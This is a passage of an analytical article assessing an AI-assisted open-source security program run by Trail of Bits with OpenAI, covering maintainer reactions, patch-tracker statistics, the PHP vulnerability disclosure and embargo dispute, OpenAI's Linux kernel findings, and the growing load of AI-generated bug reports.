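Trail of Bits' page for the program has nine statements from maintainers, all favourable. Most praise the accuracy of the reports. One maintainer's project had been through a security audit the year before, and "countless people" had since run AI tools on its code. The program still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, and the maintainer considered its reports the best the project had received that year.

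Another maintainer wrote that every finding was correct and came with a working patch that needed only minor changes. The maintainer said other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about the project's security model, meaning what the software is supposed to protect against. This supports Trail of Bits' argument that its engineers contribute judgment that the models lack.

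A third maintainer was glad to have an experienced cryptography reviewer triage bugs and prepare patches. That engagement found bugs, some of them old, in obscure parts of the code. Several audits and an extensive search with language models had missed them.

However, Trail of Bits chose these statements, as it chose its list of press coverage, and it had the maintainers of 72 codebases to choose from. The maintainers had also just received free help and might want more. The page is good evidence that some maintainers valued the work and why they did, but it can't show how common their opinion is.

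Two maintainers also mentioned how much work the findings created. One wrote, "It will take us a while to get through them all." The other reported that the project now had "hundreds of actionable bug reports, many with proposed fixes". Both meant this as praise, but hundreds of reports are a heavy load for a small team, even when many come with a fix.

### What Stenberg wrote about cURL

Stenberg's account of the week at cURL is more useful because Trail of Bits did not select it. The 22 issues, with "few false positives", look less impressive beside the 45 findings cURL received from Anthropic's automated scanner in November. Stenberg reported that three of those 45 were not bugs and one described the problem backwards, so about 9% were wrong. A few false positives among 22 issues would probably be a higher share.

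The engineers' review therefore doesn't seem to have given cURL a cleaner list than an automated service did five months later. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic could draw on those extra months of progress in AI models, and because it called all 45 findings vulnerabilities, whereas Stenberg described the Trail of Bits list as issues of varying severity. Some of Anthropic's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

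By then, Stenberg wrote, false reports had practically disappeared. He avoided the word "slop" because the reports were usually accurate, though far too long. But the volume had not eased, and he described cURL's key maintainers as "brought to the brink of what we can muster". cURL's developers use Codex Security themselves, among other AI tools.

Since 26 October, cURL has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws publicly, hoping outsiders will help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. In June, he expected cURL to publish more than 70 vulnerabilities in 2026, but the project had already confirmed 81 by November.

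Stenberg does not blame Patch the Planet for this. Its 22 issues were a small part of the hundreds of reports cURL received, and a week of help was unlikely to change the trend.

No participating maintainer appears to have publicly rejected the help or complained about it. Go's maintainers came closest to refusing when they asked for reports without patches. The lack of complaints is some evidence that participants welcomed the help, but maintainers have to apply, so those who distrust OpenAI or dislike AI-assisted reports would mostly have stayed away.

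### What the tracker counts

On 5 November 2026, the tracker on Trail of Bits' page showed the figures below. The tracker is undated, so the figures may be some weeks older.

| Stage | Number | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch written, not yet merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch written and merged | 472 | 23% |

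Projects had merged 472 of the 679 patches written (about 70%), which fixed 23% of the 2,055 reported issues. The 70% figure is the better guide to whether maintainers want the patches. It could still rise, because the tracker lists the other 207 patches as open, not rejected.

The 23% probably understates how much of the real work is finished. Trail of Bits' more detailed page, *Issues found*, lists nearly the same totals, with 2,036 reports and 466 merged fixes. It says the total includes reports closed during triage, presumably including duplicates and false alarms. The issues awaiting a patch, open fixes and merged fixes add up to exactly 2,036, so the closed reports must be counted somewhere among them. They are most likely counted as awaiting a patch, which would make the backlog look larger than it is.

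In the first week, projects merged 37 of 64 pull requests, or 58%. The later 70% is roughly comparable, and one would expect an increase as maintainers work through what they have received. However, the early pull requests included tests and new features, while the tracker covers reported issues. The first week's 19 closed issues out of 51 are not comparable with the 23%, because those 51 were only the public entries on GitHub and the tracker is meant to cover every issue found.

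*Issues found* also lists the project and severity of each merged fix. Nearly half of the fixes (226 of 466) are in Scapy, a Python tool for creating and inspecting network traffic. vLLM, which runs language models, has 45 and cURL has 21. Only 32 of the 70 codebases then under review have a merged fix on the list.

The list rates 73 of the fixes as high severity and none as critical. Just over 40 have no rating. Scapy accounts for 51 of the 73, and many of these fix bugs that let malformed traffic stop Scapy from recording. Such a bug matters to an analyst who relies on the recording, but it endangers far fewer people than a serious flaw in a web server.

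The number of merged fixes may also be higher than the number of distinct flaws. Four entries are about traffic from the PostgreSQL database stopping a Scapy recording, and they may well describe one mistake that several searches found separately. But the list is also incomplete. It has no entry for NATS, which merged a fix in the first week.

Severity ratings can also differ from a project's own judgment. The list rates ten of the 21 cURL fixes as medium, but Stenberg's team had confirmed only one vulnerability among the 22 issues it received in June. Later reports may explain part of the difference, but a "medium" rating does not necessarily mean that the maintainers considered the bug a vulnerability.

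Published security advisories offer a partial, independent check on the count. *Vulnerability Credits*, a page run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, collects the acknowledgments in them. By August it listed at least 34 credits to Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI". In 26 of these, the software company Red Hat thanked the same engineer, Paul Bottinelli. Someone other than the program's organisers had decided that these flaws deserved a public warning. OpenAI was reporting 143 accepted patches at the time. The gap is unsurprising because many bugs need a fix but no advisory.

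Neither version of the tracker gives the time between a report and its fix, which would be one of the best measures of the program's value. That time varies widely between cases. Maintainers fixed eight flaws in aiohttp within hours, while PHP took ten weeks.

### Whether the queue gets shorter

Trail of Bits' figures support its argument that finding bugs is now the easy part. About two-thirds of the reported issues had no patch, and only a tenth had a finished patch waiting to be merged, so the main delay was in producing fixes.

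But the program was supposed to take over the work of producing fixes, and Trail of Bits has reported problems much faster than anyone has repaired them. On the busiest day, 2 June, the tracker recorded 224 reports, 11% of the total on *Issues found*. Engineers can't write, test and discuss patches nearly that fast.

In the short run, the program has probably lengthened many maintainers' queues. The 1,376 issues without a patch average 19 per codebase, though the distribution is surely very uneven. Some of those reports are already closed, but someone still has to decide what to do about each open one.

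Whether the program saves maintainers work over a longer period depends on what would have happened without it. Stenberg said of Anthropic's scan that if cURL had not asked for it, other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. If the same is true of Patch the Planet, the program saves work, because a maintainer gets a well-checked report with a patch instead of a worse report later.

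The maintainers' praise partly weakens this defence. A bug that several audits and an earlier AI search had missed might not have reached the maintainer's queue for years. It would also have stayed in the software, so fixing it may help users even if it makes the maintainer busier. But OpenAI's promise was about the maintainer's burden. Testing that promise properly would require a record of the hours maintainers spent on security before and after an engagement, and neither company appears to have published one.

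### The PHP flaws

The program's most serious known finding was in PHP, a language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts the finding's history and is unusually frank about the project's own failings.

A developer working for the foundation noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while repairing a problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit the flaw. Every possible fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and also blames a lack of people.

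In 2026 the foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, and Calif began an audit on 30 July. The main events that followed were these:

- 11 August: A Calif researcher reported that the old problem could let an attacker run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day.
- 24 August: Wiz reported further ways to attack it.
- 18 September: OpenAI reported more.
- 21 October: PHP released versions that fixed this flaw and a second, related one.

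PHP's own maintainers led the fixes, with help from the coalition that OpenAI led. The foundation's security staff made the fixes their top priority from 11 August and eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. AI helped them check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person worked on every patch. The foundation wrote that several people could work on the problem full time only because it could pay them.

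The parties meant to keep the flaws secret until everyone could install the fix. This worked until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Calif also published a video of its demonstration by mistake, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. The foundation brought the release forward by a day.

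Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, published packages containing the fix before PHP released it. Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. Attackers could study the packages to work out what the fix changed. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo.

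Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of working attacks had justified the early release. Barnes argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (*PHP News*, 2026) that those reports did not hold up. The foundation had examined several attack programs circulating at the time and found none that worked.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, The Stack's editor, Krazit (2026), wrote that the process was in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but broke down at the decisive moment. This seems fair, because the program found a dangerous flaw and helped a small team prepare for it, but one of its four organisations then made one of the mistakes that spoiled the disclosure.

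OpenAI later published a five-stage plan for handling such flaws, based on the PHP case. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. If OpenAI follows the plan, there is less reason to fear that it will choose which security vendors are warned early.

OpenAI's claim that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did appeared in The Next Web, an article by Constantin (2026), and *PHP2Shell*. As far as anyone knows, no attacker had found them first, but a human developer had seen the cause of one flaw two years earlier. Calif's contribution was to show that this flaw was dangerous.

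The case therefore only partly supports the claim that patching is now the bottleneck. PHP's developers had a known problem that they could not agree how to fix. But another discovery ended the deadlock, because proof of a working attack made delay indefensible. Money was also part of the problem. A second Next Web article, *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), reported that the foundation wanted companies that run on PHP to fund its security work.

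Merging a patch did not protect everyone. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the fix. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get it. Trail of Bits' tracker follows patches only until they are merged, so even a complete count of accepted patches would not show how many users are safer.

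### The Linux kernel reports in November

In early November, OpenAI announced that a chain of AI agents had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes. This was OpenAI's own research, and Trail of Bits' list of merged fixes includes none for the kernel. Much of the coverage blurred the difference between finding and fixing flaws even more than the June reports on Patch the Planet had.

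*1 280 dollars pour dénicher et exploiter une faille du noyau Linux* (Baba Aissa, 2026), published on the French technology site Numerama, was the most careful article. It attributed the results to OpenAI with the verb "affirme" (claims), used the conditional mood for the 948 flaws, and stated in its summary that human researchers still had to review the output.

The price appealed to headline writers. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026), published in SecurityWeek, put the total cost at about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. This figure covers the cost of the search to OpenAI, but not the time the kernel's maintainers will spend on the results.

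The fixes caused more confusion. *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux* (Claessens, 2026), published by Clubic, another French site, reported that OpenAI had prepared patches and sent several hundred to the Linux community for review. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), would lead most readers to think that the flaws were gone. The line beneath it added that a third of the flaws were already being discussed publicly, so not all were new discoveries.

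Journal du Geek went further, turning the 948 flaws into 948 fixes in its headline, *Cette puissante IA a généré 948 correctifs de failles Linux d’un coup* (Rakt, 2026), although the summary mentioned only hundreds. The article also linked the work to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had just launched, while Kovacs attributed it to an unreleased model.

In June, OpenAI had reported 24 working demonstrations of the same general type of kernel flaw, about a fortieth of the November total. OpenAI may have spent much more on the later search, so the increase doesn't measure how much the models improved, but it does show how quickly the number of findings can grow. Sending patches with the findings is considerably better than sending reports alone, but each of the several hundred patches still needs a review by someone who knows the kernel.

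### The load on other projects

BeGeek and others had wondered how long Patch the Planet would last and whether it could grow. It was still running in the autumn, and it had expanded from 19 projects in the first week to 72 codebases. The growth is a little smaller than it looks, because some projects, such as the messaging service SimpleX, have more than one codebase on the list. PHP received much more than the standard week, because Trail of Bits began its own audit after Calif's.

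The number of AI-assisted reports grew too. Between 1 July and late October, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. PHP was receiving help from the program for most of that time, but Calif and OpenAI couldn't stop other people from sending it bad reports.

Google had the same trouble despite having far more money and staff. On 1 October it stopped accepting submissions to the scheme that pays for reports of flaws in its open-source software. Automated reports had overwhelmed it and almost none described a real flaw, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *L'IA a tué (pour l'instant) l'un des programmes de sécurité de Google*. Stenberg, by contrast, had found that false reports had nearly vanished, possibly because cURL had stopped paying for reports in January, while Google still offered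 rewards, which encourage people to submit anything that might earn one.

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, had a problem closer to cURL's. Numerama's weekly summary of 8 November reported that PostgreSQL 19 fell behind schedule because AI tools were reporting more bugs than the project could handle (Baba Aissa (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra répare Qwen sans le réentraîner*).

Patch the Planet did not cause either problem, and a program of its size could not have prevented them. Google mainly needs to get rid of false reports, so a better filter would help. PostgreSQL needs people who can fix bugs without delaying the next version, and Trail of Bits can supply such people to only a few projects at a time.
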